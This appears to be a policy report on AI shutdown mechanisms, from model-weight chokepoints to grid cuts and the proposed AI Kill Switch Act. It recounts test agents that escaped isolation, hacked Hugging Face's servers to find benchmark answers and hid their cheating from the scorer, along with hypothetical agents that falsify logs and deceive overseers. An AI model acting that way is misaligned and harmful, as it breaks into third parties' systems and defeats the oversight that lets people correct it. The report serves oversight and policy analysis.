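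How much these chokepoints help depends on the harm. Flooding the internet with fraudulent messages takes a lot of computing, so closing the largest hosts would remove much of the problem even if some copies survived. But if a group needs a model for only a few days to plan an attack, a single missed copy may be enough. Training a new frontier model requires far more chips than running an existing one, even if developers learn to spread the training over many sites, so controlling chips works better for delaying new models than for shutting down existing ones.

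Smaller models need much less hardware. By November 2026, Willison was running Qwen 3.8 27B, about a hundredth the size of Kimi K3, on a laptop. Such a model is weaker, but its owner pays no usage fees and needs no hosting company, so an authority that wanted to stop it would have to find the laptop.

### Removing abilities before release

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, it controls every copy and can limit what all of them will be able to do. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026, promising to publish the weights by 4 November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

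Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more training. The model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as that training increased. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data it used midway through training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where the developer rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. Moonshot removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks.

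To measure the effect, Moonshot compared versions of the model on its own test of exploiting flaws in real software. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released model solved 81 per cent. The original Kimi K3 solved 33.3 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The removals therefore doubled the failure rate but prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

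Maier calls the effect modest, since 81 per cent is a high score for a model that anyone can download. A stricter filter might not be easy to build. Much of the knowledge needed to repair a flaw is also useful for exploiting it, so removing more material could make the model worse at ordinary programming. Moonshot also wants defenders to be able to use the model, for example to check old software that seldom gets a security review.

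Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model on hacking material. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, so a better hacking tool was already available to download. Much like the firm that stops alone in the ten-firm example, Moonshot gave up some performance while its competitors carried on.

In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities. If the final version covers open-weight releases, it will bind every Chinese developer at once, including the makers of several of the strongest open models. The rule would have to apply before a model is published, because afterwards its files can be copied freely across borders.

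### Agents on one machine, models on another

Many AI agents run on two companies' computers. A program on the owner's machine stores the instructions, the passwords and a record of progress. It sends a description of the situation to a model, which returns the next step, such as opening a file or sending a message. The program carries out that step and sends back the result to get the next one. The owner can halt the agent by closing the program. If the model runs on a developer's servers, the developer can also halt the agent by refusing the next request.

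OpenClaw, a free AI agent created by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, spread rapidly in early 2026. People installed it on their own computers and connected it to their email and messaging accounts. Many of them paid for a model from a large developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. No company could shut down all the installations, which had thousands of separate owners, but each of the few large developers could cut off those that used its model.

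A provider that wanted to use this power selectively would first have to recognise the harmful agents. It sees the requests they send, but one step of a fraud may look like ordinary office work. It could refuse all requests from OpenClaw, but that would also cut off every harmless OpenClaw user.

The owners could also switch to another provider. Greenberg Traurig advised companies that had built Fable 5 into their software to consider rerouting requests to another model and to check what their systems did automatically when a model was unavailable. An agent with an automatic fallback might lose access to its first model and continue with a second before anyone noticed. Stopping it from outside would require every provider it could use to refuse its requests.

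An agent that runs on a local open-weight model does not need a model provider. OpenClaw can use such a model, but its owner then has to accept a weaker model or buy expensive hardware. That disadvantage shrinks as open models improve, so the dependence on central providers that existed in early 2026 may not last. The agent would still need an internet connection and accounts with email or other services if its work involved other people, and those services could refuse it.

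### The Hugging Face incident

Even a single company that owns the agents, the model and the computers can fail to switch the agents off because nobody realises they need stopping. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The break-in ended on 13 July, and OpenAI took another week to discover that its own agents were probably responsible.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet. Many looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks, and some inferred that Hugging Face might have them.

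*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. They counted about 1,200 agents, each in its own test environment, that exchanged messages through an internal service. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and roughly 5 per cent came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month.

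According to OpenAI's technical report, in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm that staff traced to agents in an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats this as one of several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

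On 4 July the agents sent so much traffic through the internal service that it stopped working. Staff investigated the next day and found that agents had taken control of it. The staff shut it down, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents were exchanging messages again in a new way and had reached the internet. These events fit Gruetzemacher's warning about lifting containment too early, since the staff had closed one route but the agents still had the same tasks and the same reason to look for answers elsewhere.

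Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, puts the total at 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and closed it off. When it announced the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it did not know which model had powered the agents. Because it had not identified their owner, it could not switch the agents off and could only protect its own servers.

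The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's agents were still active on the company's own network, and on 19 July some of them gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems. Others, running on a different unreleased model, regained access with material that earlier agents had left behind. A new alarm that day led to an investigation, and on 20 July the two companies found they were looking at the same stolen credentials.

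OpenAI then stopped the ExploitGym tests and blocked them from running again. It reported that all work using the research model's family had ended by 23 July, and on 25 July it halted all training and use of the model itself. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, after staff found it running with little traffic. The company took 23 days from the June alarm to connect its agents with the attack, and another nine to shut down the last version.

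OpenAI met every condition for an off-switch except the first. It owned the computers, had full authority over them and could stop a test quickly. But different people saw the message exchange in May and led the response in July, and the July leaders did not at first understand the significance of the exchange. OpenAI was also not using the monitoring system from its public products on these tests. When it later ran that system on records of the incident, it found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

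Stopping the agents also meant that OpenAI had to accept slower research while it repaired its systems. Axios reported in late August that the company was still pausing some work and had delayed its next model, Astra. A worse intrusion could have done far more harm than these delays, but on 27 June the staff on call knew that a shutdown would interrupt work and did not yet recognise the danger.

The incident also complicates the case against open-weight models. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack data. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. If a government had somehow recalled every open-weight model, Hugging Face would have lost the tool it used to understand the attack, and OpenAI's agents would have been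 unaffected.

### Were the agents "rogue"?

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, objects to the many headlines that called the agents rogue, a word that suggests they had rebelled. He argues in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the system did what OpenAI had asked and cheated to do it. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis likewise told Forlini that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It ran every destructive command to Hugging Face's cloud provider only as a simulation.

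Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks "rogue" is fair if it means behaviour far outside what the developer intended. Hacking another company was not an acceptable way to pass the test. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research supports parts of both views. Many agents worked on hiding their cheating from the automatic scorer, so they were doing more than following instructions too literally. But they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

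Woodward's description is more useful for designing an off-switch because it shows how little has to go wrong. At OpenAI, it was enough to have persistent agents with tasks they could not solve as intended and staff who underestimated them, without any model wishing to escape. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. In August, Kimi K3 left its test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online. OpenAI could withdraw its research model from use, but Moonshot had already published Kimi K3's weights.

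Agents that deliberately copied themselves to new machines and paid for their own computing would be even harder to stop. Daily AI Bites' *METR Study* quotes METR as expecting unauthorised AI deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months. However, using other people's servers for a few days, as OpenAI's agents did, is much easier than running indefinitely without an owner.

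### Five ways to run a model

Each way of running a model meets a different set of the six conditions. The ratings apply when the authorities want to stop all harmful use, not just reduce it.

| Deployment | Can someone locate it? | Can someone reach it? | Who has authority? | How fast is a stop? | Does it stay stopped? | What does stopping cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model on its developer's servers, such as Fable 5 | Yes | Yes | The developer, under its government's laws | Hours | Yes, while the developer complies | All users lose the model, but many can switch to another |
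| A company's own test agents, as in the Hugging Face incident | Only if staff recognise the warnings | Yes | The company | Hours for a test, days for every version | Only if staff also remove the cause | Delayed research |
| Agents on many owners' machines that call a hosted model, such as many OpenClaw installations | Partly; harmful requests can look ordinary | Yes, through the model provider | The provider over its model, each owner over a machine | Hours | No, if owners can change models | Harmless users may lose service too |
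| Open-weight model on rented computers | Partly; hosts know their customers but may not know what they run | Yes, through the hosts | Many hosts in several countries | Hours for a known account, longer for all | No, if users can move to another host | Low for one account, high for a whole host |
| Open-weight model on its owners' hardware | Rarely all copies | One machine at a time | Each owner and many governments | Slow | No, if any copy survives | Rises steeply as the search widens |

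## Could a government cut the electricity or the internet instead?

An AI model that nobody can recall still runs on chips that need electricity, and it usually needs a network connection to affect anything outside the building. A government could try to cut off either one, but whether that would work depends mainly on how many places it has to reach. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, who thinks a cutoff switch for one site is probably "technically trivial" because "you literally unplug a cable", but calls a worldwide stop "an almost impossible thing to do".

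Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches* that an authority could disconnect anything from one chip to a whole data centre, and block anything from one internet address to many networks at once. Broader cuts do more collateral damage. To choose the narrowest cut that would work, officials have to know where the incident comes from, who controls the relevant switch and how to contact them.

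### Six steps from detection to the power grid

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) ask how American officials would cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could do it quickly within the law. They place cutting the power last among six escalating steps because it is the most costly and least precise.

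| Step | Action | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect the problem | The developer or the firm using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect the system from networks and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The system has passwords or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
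| 4 | Shut down the facility | The data-centre operator | The operator refuses, does not respond or is compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect the facility | Internet carriers, exchange points and the operator of the building | Many companies have to act, one missed route may be enough, and the legal powers are untested or fit badly |
| 6 | Cut off grid power | The utility, the grid operator or the government | Backup power keeps the machines running, or the system uses computers abroad |

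The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face got past the first two steps for a while. OpenAI did not recognise the break-in while it was happening. The agents also used exposed logins to enter at least four publicly available services, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lieu, a US congressman. OpenAI eventually stopped them at the third step by shutting down the model, so nobody had to consider cutting the power.

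If each of the first five steps had an independent one-in-five chance of failing, all five would fail in about one in 3,000 emergencies. But Colgan and colleagues argue that an adversarial system would try to make several safeguards fail at once. It could persuade, deceive or threaten the people who would order a shutdown, feed them false monitoring data, or break into the computers that would carry out the order. The estimate would be less misleading for an accident, although one careless company could still fail at several steps.

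### An agent in a leased data centre

Colgan and colleagues set aside emergencies that threaten civilisation, in which officials might ignore legal obstacles. They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware.

In their example, a mid-sized company licenses the weights of a closed frontier model, retrains it for commercial hacking and runs the resulting agent on rented capacity in a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders.

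The company's monitoring shows nothing wrong because the agent has been falsifying its logs. Cancelling the agent's known credentials would not be enough, because it has created others under the company's verified billing account and nobody has a complete list. The original developer can't shut the agent down either, because the developer's licence governs what the company may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the retrained agent or the machines.

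That leaves the data-centre operator, who could disconnect the machines but would be cutting off a paying customer whose records look normal. If private firms will not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts. They regard cutting grid power as "at best a weak backstop".

The example depends on the company staying fooled or refusing to cooperate. Once the victims traced the attacks to the company's machines, its managers would have strong reasons to disconnect them, if only to limit their own liability. The main difficulty would then be convincing a private firm quickly.

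The example also suggests that disconnecting the customer's machines inside the building would be better than cutting the building's grid supply. Cutting the grid supply would affect every tenant, and the backup generators might keep the agent running.

### Data centres that keep running

Colgan and colleagues identify five reasons an order to cut the power could fail, including the difficulty of locating a dangerous agent, backup power on site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. The agent would be hard to locate partly because the sites that could host it are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it.

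According to the white paper, backup power kept data centres running in two recent events that cut them off from the grid. Such events can be large. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Big Tech's data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators* (2025) describes how 60 of the more than 200 data centres in a 30-square-mile area of Northern Virginia suddenly left the grid one day in the summer of 2024 and switched to their own generators. A standard safety mechanism had disconnected them to protect their electronics.

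A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when 3.8 gigawatts of demand dropped off the grid in the same region. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, reports that this was the largest such event in the history of PJM, the regional grid operator. ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей* (2026) attributes it to a power-line fault in Ashburn, after which large operators briefly ran on backup generators. The computers were thus built to survive a loss of grid power, which is what a government would cause by cutting off their supply.

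Generators eventually run out of fuel, but that can take a long time. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* cites Virginia's environmental regulator as saying that data centres ran on backup power for several days in 2025 after a substation fire. A government could shorten that time by stopping fuel deliveries, but an agent that was stealing money or spreading could still continue for days.

Some planned data centres will hardly depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that one firm is tracking 12 projects with on-site power as their main supply, totalling about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. Many of these may face delays. In New Mexico, for example, an official rejected a gas pipeline for a 2.5-gigawatt campus. Authorities could try to shut down a gas-powered site by cutting off its gas, but a small off-grid data centre in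 Virginia ran on diesel when it lost its gas turbines for 24 hours.

Disconnecting many data centres at once could also cause blackouts elsewhere, because power stations would suddenly be producing more electricity than customers were using. After the disconnection in 2024, PJM and the local utility scrambled to prevent widespread blackouts, according to Quartz (2026). E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid* compares this to kitchen lights flickering when someone turns off a large appliance, but suddenly losing a gigawatt of demand, enough for about 750,000 homes, would have "massive impacts across the grid". Officials would therefore probably have to disconnect the largest sites in stages, which would give a mobile agent more time to leave.

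### Emergency powers written for other emergencies

American emergency law on electricity exists mainly to maintain supply. *The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, explains that Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Department of Energy order the temporary connection of power plants or transmission lines during a war or an emergency. Officials would have to interpret that authority very broadly to order a utility to disconnect one customer because of the software it runs.

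Since January 2026, the department has also issued emergency orders authorising some grid operators to make large customers, including data centres, switch to backup generators when electricity is scarce. The grid operator PJM warned data centres in early July to be ready to switch within 15 minutes, but Spotlight PA (2026) reported that neither PJM nor SPP, another operator, had used the authority. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, describes a similar order in October. These orders free electricity for other customers but leave the data centres' computers running, so they would not stop an AI system.

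There is some legal precedent for going further. pv magazine describes a "kill switch" law that lets utilities forcibly disconnect large, noncritical users such as data centres during grid emergencies. Utilities therefore need to be able to cut off these customers on demand. But the law covers electricity shortages, so a court might not accept it as authority to stop a dangerous agent when the grid was working normally. The customers would also still have their generators.

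Governments can sometimes act quickly by using a law meant for something else, as the US government did when it used export controls against Fable 5. Anthropic obeyed that order, but Colgan and colleagues are concerned with cases where a company will not or cannot act. They complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and give too little detail about how to carry out that decision.

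The white paper considers only American authority and the places where people are running models, leaving out international coordination and controls built into the models. It also acknowledges that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere before officials detect it and issue an order. Cutting the power looks weak even against an agent that stays on hardware the authorities can identify. Some proposed shutdown controls inside the chips would at least avoid the problem of backup generators.

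### What would it take to shut down the internet?

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers a far more extreme case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens human survival or the continuity of the US government. Vermeer looks for measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. One is to shut down the internet to keep the AI from copying itself to more machines and coordinating its existing copies.

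The internet consists of about 200,000 separately run networks. Each network uses a common routing system to announce which addresses it can reach, and these announcements determine the paths data can take between networks. If the large backbone companies all withdrew their announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable.

No single party can shut down the global internet. There is no published list of the backbone companies, and most are probably outside the United States. Each has its own policies, and automated monitoring might detect the disruption and reverse it. A capable AI might also find routes through smaller networks. The US government would have a better chance of controlling only the American backbone companies, which might isolate the United States from the rest of the world.

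The domain name system looks more centralised than routing. It translates the names of websites and other services into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system, which have nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the organisations have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer therefore thinks the system might be an easier target.

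Shutting down the root servers would not stop name lookups immediately, because many other servers keep temporary copies of the records. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. Even then, anyone who knew the numerical addresses could still connect. An AI could store these addresses in advance, but people would struggle without names. The shutdown might therefore disrupt the response to the AI more than it would disrupt the AI itself.

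A government could instead attack the physical connections. Many networks pass traffic to one another in buildings called internet exchange points. By one count, there are more than 1,500 of these. There are also more than 600 active or planned undersea cables.

Traffic is much more concentrated than these totals suggest. The data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, carried an estimated 50 to 70 per cent of the world's internet traffic in 2016. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of traffic. But domestic connections, satellites and private links between large companies would remain. Disconnecting all the exchange points would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and Vermeer thinks a complete physical shutdown could not be done quickly enough to be useful.

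Even a successful shutdown would leave the AI on the machines it had already reached. In Gruetzemacher's terms, this would be containment without neutralisation. People would still have to find and remove the copies without the internet to coordinate the search. The shutdown could also disrupt payments, emergency services and the control systems of power and water companies.

### Nuclear pulses

Vermeer also examines detonating nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and can damage the electronics attached to them. At a peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, even a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, enough to destroy some small components.

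A weapon generally has to explode less than 100 kilometres up to produce the strongest pulse, which limits the area it can affect. One detonation could affect more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 of them would receive more than three-quarters of the peak strength. Vermeer estimates that it would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States at that level. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. The detonations would also have to be spaced out, because each one temporarily reduces the atmosphere's ability to produce another pulse.

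Nobody knows how much damage the pulse would do indoors. A windowless building with metal siding weakens it about tenfold, and many modern devices have some protection against voltage surges. Large data centres, the likely main targets, may be especially well shielded. The attack might do more damage to the long cables of the power grid, which people would need as much as the AI did. If the AI survived in shielded machines or restored itself from backups, the attack would have badly weakened its opponents without stopping it.

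Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. In the earlier inequality, *K*, the damage done by the attempt, could then be as large as *H*, the harm it was meant to prevent, while *p*, the chance of success, would still be unknown. Vermeer concludes that the conditions for a useful attack are extremely unlikely to all be met at once. If the authorities knew where the AI was running, they would do better to cut off a data centre or a region.

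### Using AI against AI

Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AI programs that spread from computer to computer and fight the rogue system. One type, which his RAND colleague Edward Geist calls "digital vermin", would keep computers busy with useless calculations so that the rogue AI could not use the machines. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would search for copies of the rogue system and delete them.

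The kill program that someone sent to Mozi-infected devices was a primitive version of this idea, although Mozi did not try to counter it. A program facing a capable AI would have to adapt to the AI's countermeasures. Restrictions that kept the program under human control might make it too weak to defeat the AI, but loosening them might create a second rogue system. Vermeer considers leaving out the digital vermin's off-switch because the rogue AI could discover it and use it to shut them down.

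The defenders might have an important advantage, because they could run a hunter/killer program on whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal computing power wherever it could. Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown, but he describes the approach as highly speculative. Nobody has shown that such a program could be both strong enough to defeat a rogue AI and easy enough to control.

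### How much could a partial cut achieve?

Vermeer is pessimistic about a worldwide stop partly because of the scenario he chose. He excludes local measures, such as cutting the power to individual data centres, and assumes that the United States has no time to organise a joint response with other countries. If they had planned together beforehand, he thinks they could respond with rapid local, regional and national measures instead. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND exercises that simulate part of this problem. In four sessions, participants playing senior American officials had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

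A partial regional disconnection could also help. Removing the fastest routes would force an AI to use slower ones, which would delay the copying of large models. Kimi K3's weights would take about two weeks to transfer at 10 megabits per second, compared with three and a half hours at one gigabit per second. A model a hundredth the size would take only three and a half hours at the slower speed, and a short instruction to an existing copy would arrive almost immediately. Slower connections would therefore hinder the spread of the largest models much more than they would hinder coordination between copies. They would not affect copies that people had already downloaded, or transfers inside a data centre.

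Agents that call a model hosted elsewhere are more vulnerable, because a regional cut could separate them from every provider they might switch to.

Slowing the spread may be enough if the disconnection doesn't also slow the defenders. In the earlier example of a harmful program, copies doubled every two days, and the authorities removed them too slowly to keep up. Suppose a partial disconnection reduced the program's growth rate by a third. If removals stayed at 0.25 a day, the number of copies would halve about every five weeks. But if the disconnection also slowed removals by a third, the number would still double about every 11 days. A partial cut therefore works best when the defenders have their own means of communication and know which machines to clean.

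Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, argue against treating superintelligence as all-powerful, because it would still be subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics. It could not run on a machine without power or send data through a disconnected cable. A complete local cut is therefore certain to stop the machines it reaches, but the authorities would still have to find the others.

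Vermeer told Hall that local interventions could have dealt with the incidents seen by September 2026. The Hugging Face incident supports this, since Hugging Face closed off its own servers and OpenAI shut down the model without interrupting anyone else's electricity or internet. But most of the delay came before OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, and a faster way to cut the power would have saved very little of that time.

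## If a switch exists, who may use it, and why might they not?

The US government had to rely on export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the order exposed how the government has enormous power to treat advanced AI as a national-security asset, but no coherent legal framework for when to use that power or by what standard.

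Even with clear authority, officials may not know what to switch off, the people who stop a system may lose more than they gain, and too many others may depend on it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Most of the working switches belong to companies. Feldgoise and colleagues call whoever has technical control over a switch its "intervention owner", who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), AI companies are already building emergency brakes, although nobody has a single switch that would shut off AI. A law could require companies to keep these brakes working and specify who may order their use.

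The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US Congress, would do both. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Lieu said the Hugging Face break-in showed the need for the bill, but the draft he posted is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents.

The bill would apply to a company that operates an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The computing power would be valued at the going American cloud price. For example, if renting a chip costs $2 an hour, $100 million would cover 50 million chip-hours, or about 23,000 chips running for three months. The secretary of homeland security would update these definitions within 90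 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

Companies would have to be able to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend accounts or patterns of use that look risky, and shut the whole system down. The secretary, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, could order any of these steps after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Before giving an order, the secretary would have to determine that one of these incidents had occurred:

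- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It hid an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

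Only the second requires harm, so officials could act before anyone was hurt. But the incident must already have happened, so they could not act on a strong suspicion. All four involve an AI system doing something its makers or operators did not want. In the ten-firm example, every system does what its owner wants, so the secretary would have no grounds for an order. Even the June order against Fable 5 might not have qualified, because Amazon's researchers had obtained dangerous information from the model by asking for it, which is closer to misuse than to a model acting against its instructions.

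Any order would have to be proportionate to the incident. When writing the rules, the secretary would have to consider a graded set of responses, from slowing a model down or disabling one of its abilities to suspending it or shutting it down. One option is to move whatever depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. The secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

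A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would then check, if necessary by inspecting the site. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and would have to obey in the meantime. A request not answered within five days would count as refused. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

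Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The larger fine is nearly fifteen days' revenue for the smallest company covered, which takes in about $1.4 million a day from its AI. It is about 15 per cent of one day's revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. The attorney general could also ask a court to intervene, which might matter more to a company of that size. The bill contains no criminal penalties.

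### Would it have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

The bill excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming is a deliberate search for a system's flaws, and under the bill it has to take place in a controlled environment. OpenAI's agents had left their controlled environment when they broke into Hugging Face. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that the exclusion still covers an ExploitGym run.

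Most of the attack also came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. It is unclear whether the bill covers only models that a company has sold, or any model if the company has sold another of that kind. The first reading would exempt every new model in its first year, because the model would have earned nothing the year before, so the drafters probably meant the second.

Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If the 15 days had started with the alarm on 27 June, OpenAI's report would have been due on 12 July, the day before the break-in ended. They might have started later, because the staff who saw the alarm did not recognise what it meant.

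The bill is weakest on open-weight models. It mentions how a company releases its weights only as one factor for the secretary to consider when revising the definitions. It would not obviously cover a developer that published weights without selling access. It might cover a large American cloud company that hosted an open model and earned enough from it, but that company could shut down only the copies on its own machines. The bill also exempts anyone who offers a system solely for personal, academic or non-commercial use. Its revenue threshold would probably exempt the mid-sized company in Colgan and colleagues' example, whose retrained model hacks hospitals from a leased data centre.

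Foreign operators are another problem. The Department of Homeland Security could investigate abroad where the law allowed, and a company with American customers might comply to keep those customers. But the department would have little power over a company with no business in the United States, and none over a criminal group that had downloaded Kimi K3.

These omissions partly reflect where Lieu thinks the danger is. In August he urged Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). He had good evidence, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed such incidents. The bill would give officials clearer power over closed-weight models, which are the easiest to switch off.

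It is still only a bill, listed in the U.S. Congress record as H.R. 9917, introduced in the House. In mid-November, Feldgoise and colleagues were still describing such measures as proposals. They also link to a Senate bill, another House member's announcement of kill-switch legislation and an executive order that California's governor issued in September to advance the creation of an AI kill switch. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could make the United States less competitive in AI. Mark Beall, whose AI Policy Network supports the bill, replies that "brakes are the reason cars go fast".

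### Why Britain said no

British legislators proposed a broader power in the summer of 2026. ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* gives the text of the Labour MP's proposed change to a cybersecurity bill. The change would have let ministers take "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an AI emergency. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* quotes him calling them a "vital safety net".

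The UK government rejected the proposal for an AI kill switch on 11 September. *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (Lloyd, 2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". The Cabinet Office told the BBC that blocking access to models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The proposal can still go through Parliament, but the government's opposition makes it unlikely to become law, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes the BBC's report. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also thought a British switch would do little, because the country would still be "steamrolled" by superintelligent systems built in the United States.

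This is a good argument against relying on a British switch to stop AI development, but a much weaker one against having the switch. Sobel's amendment concerned data centres as well as access to models. If an AI system in a British data centre were attacking hospitals, shutting it down could still help even if similar systems existed in Virginia. Countries usually keep the power to close dangerous factories even though other countries have factories too.

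The government had a stronger argument if it meant that a national switch could give people a false sense of security. Its later position fits that view. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026) reported Andy Burnham's appeal for countries to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Such an agreement might address development abroad, but somebody in each country would still need the authority to enforce it.

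In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, a Lawfare article published in October, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) ask who would use an off-switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. They consider the answers dangerously unclear. As evidence of public fear, they cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development.

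Under the AI Kill Switch Act, all three questions would have fairly clear answers for a large American company running its own model. The secretary of homeland security would give the order, it would apply to that company's system, and it would require one of the four incidents to have occurred. The answers would not be clear if the same model ran on the computers of fifty companies in twelve countries. A judge in one country might authorise a shutdown while a minister in another refused it, and neither could say what the other forty-odd companies should do.

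### Who did it?

Even an official with full authority has to know what to stop. RAND tested this with an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which it ran four times in spring 2025 and described in a report that October. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 people played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. Smith and colleagues recruited 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts.

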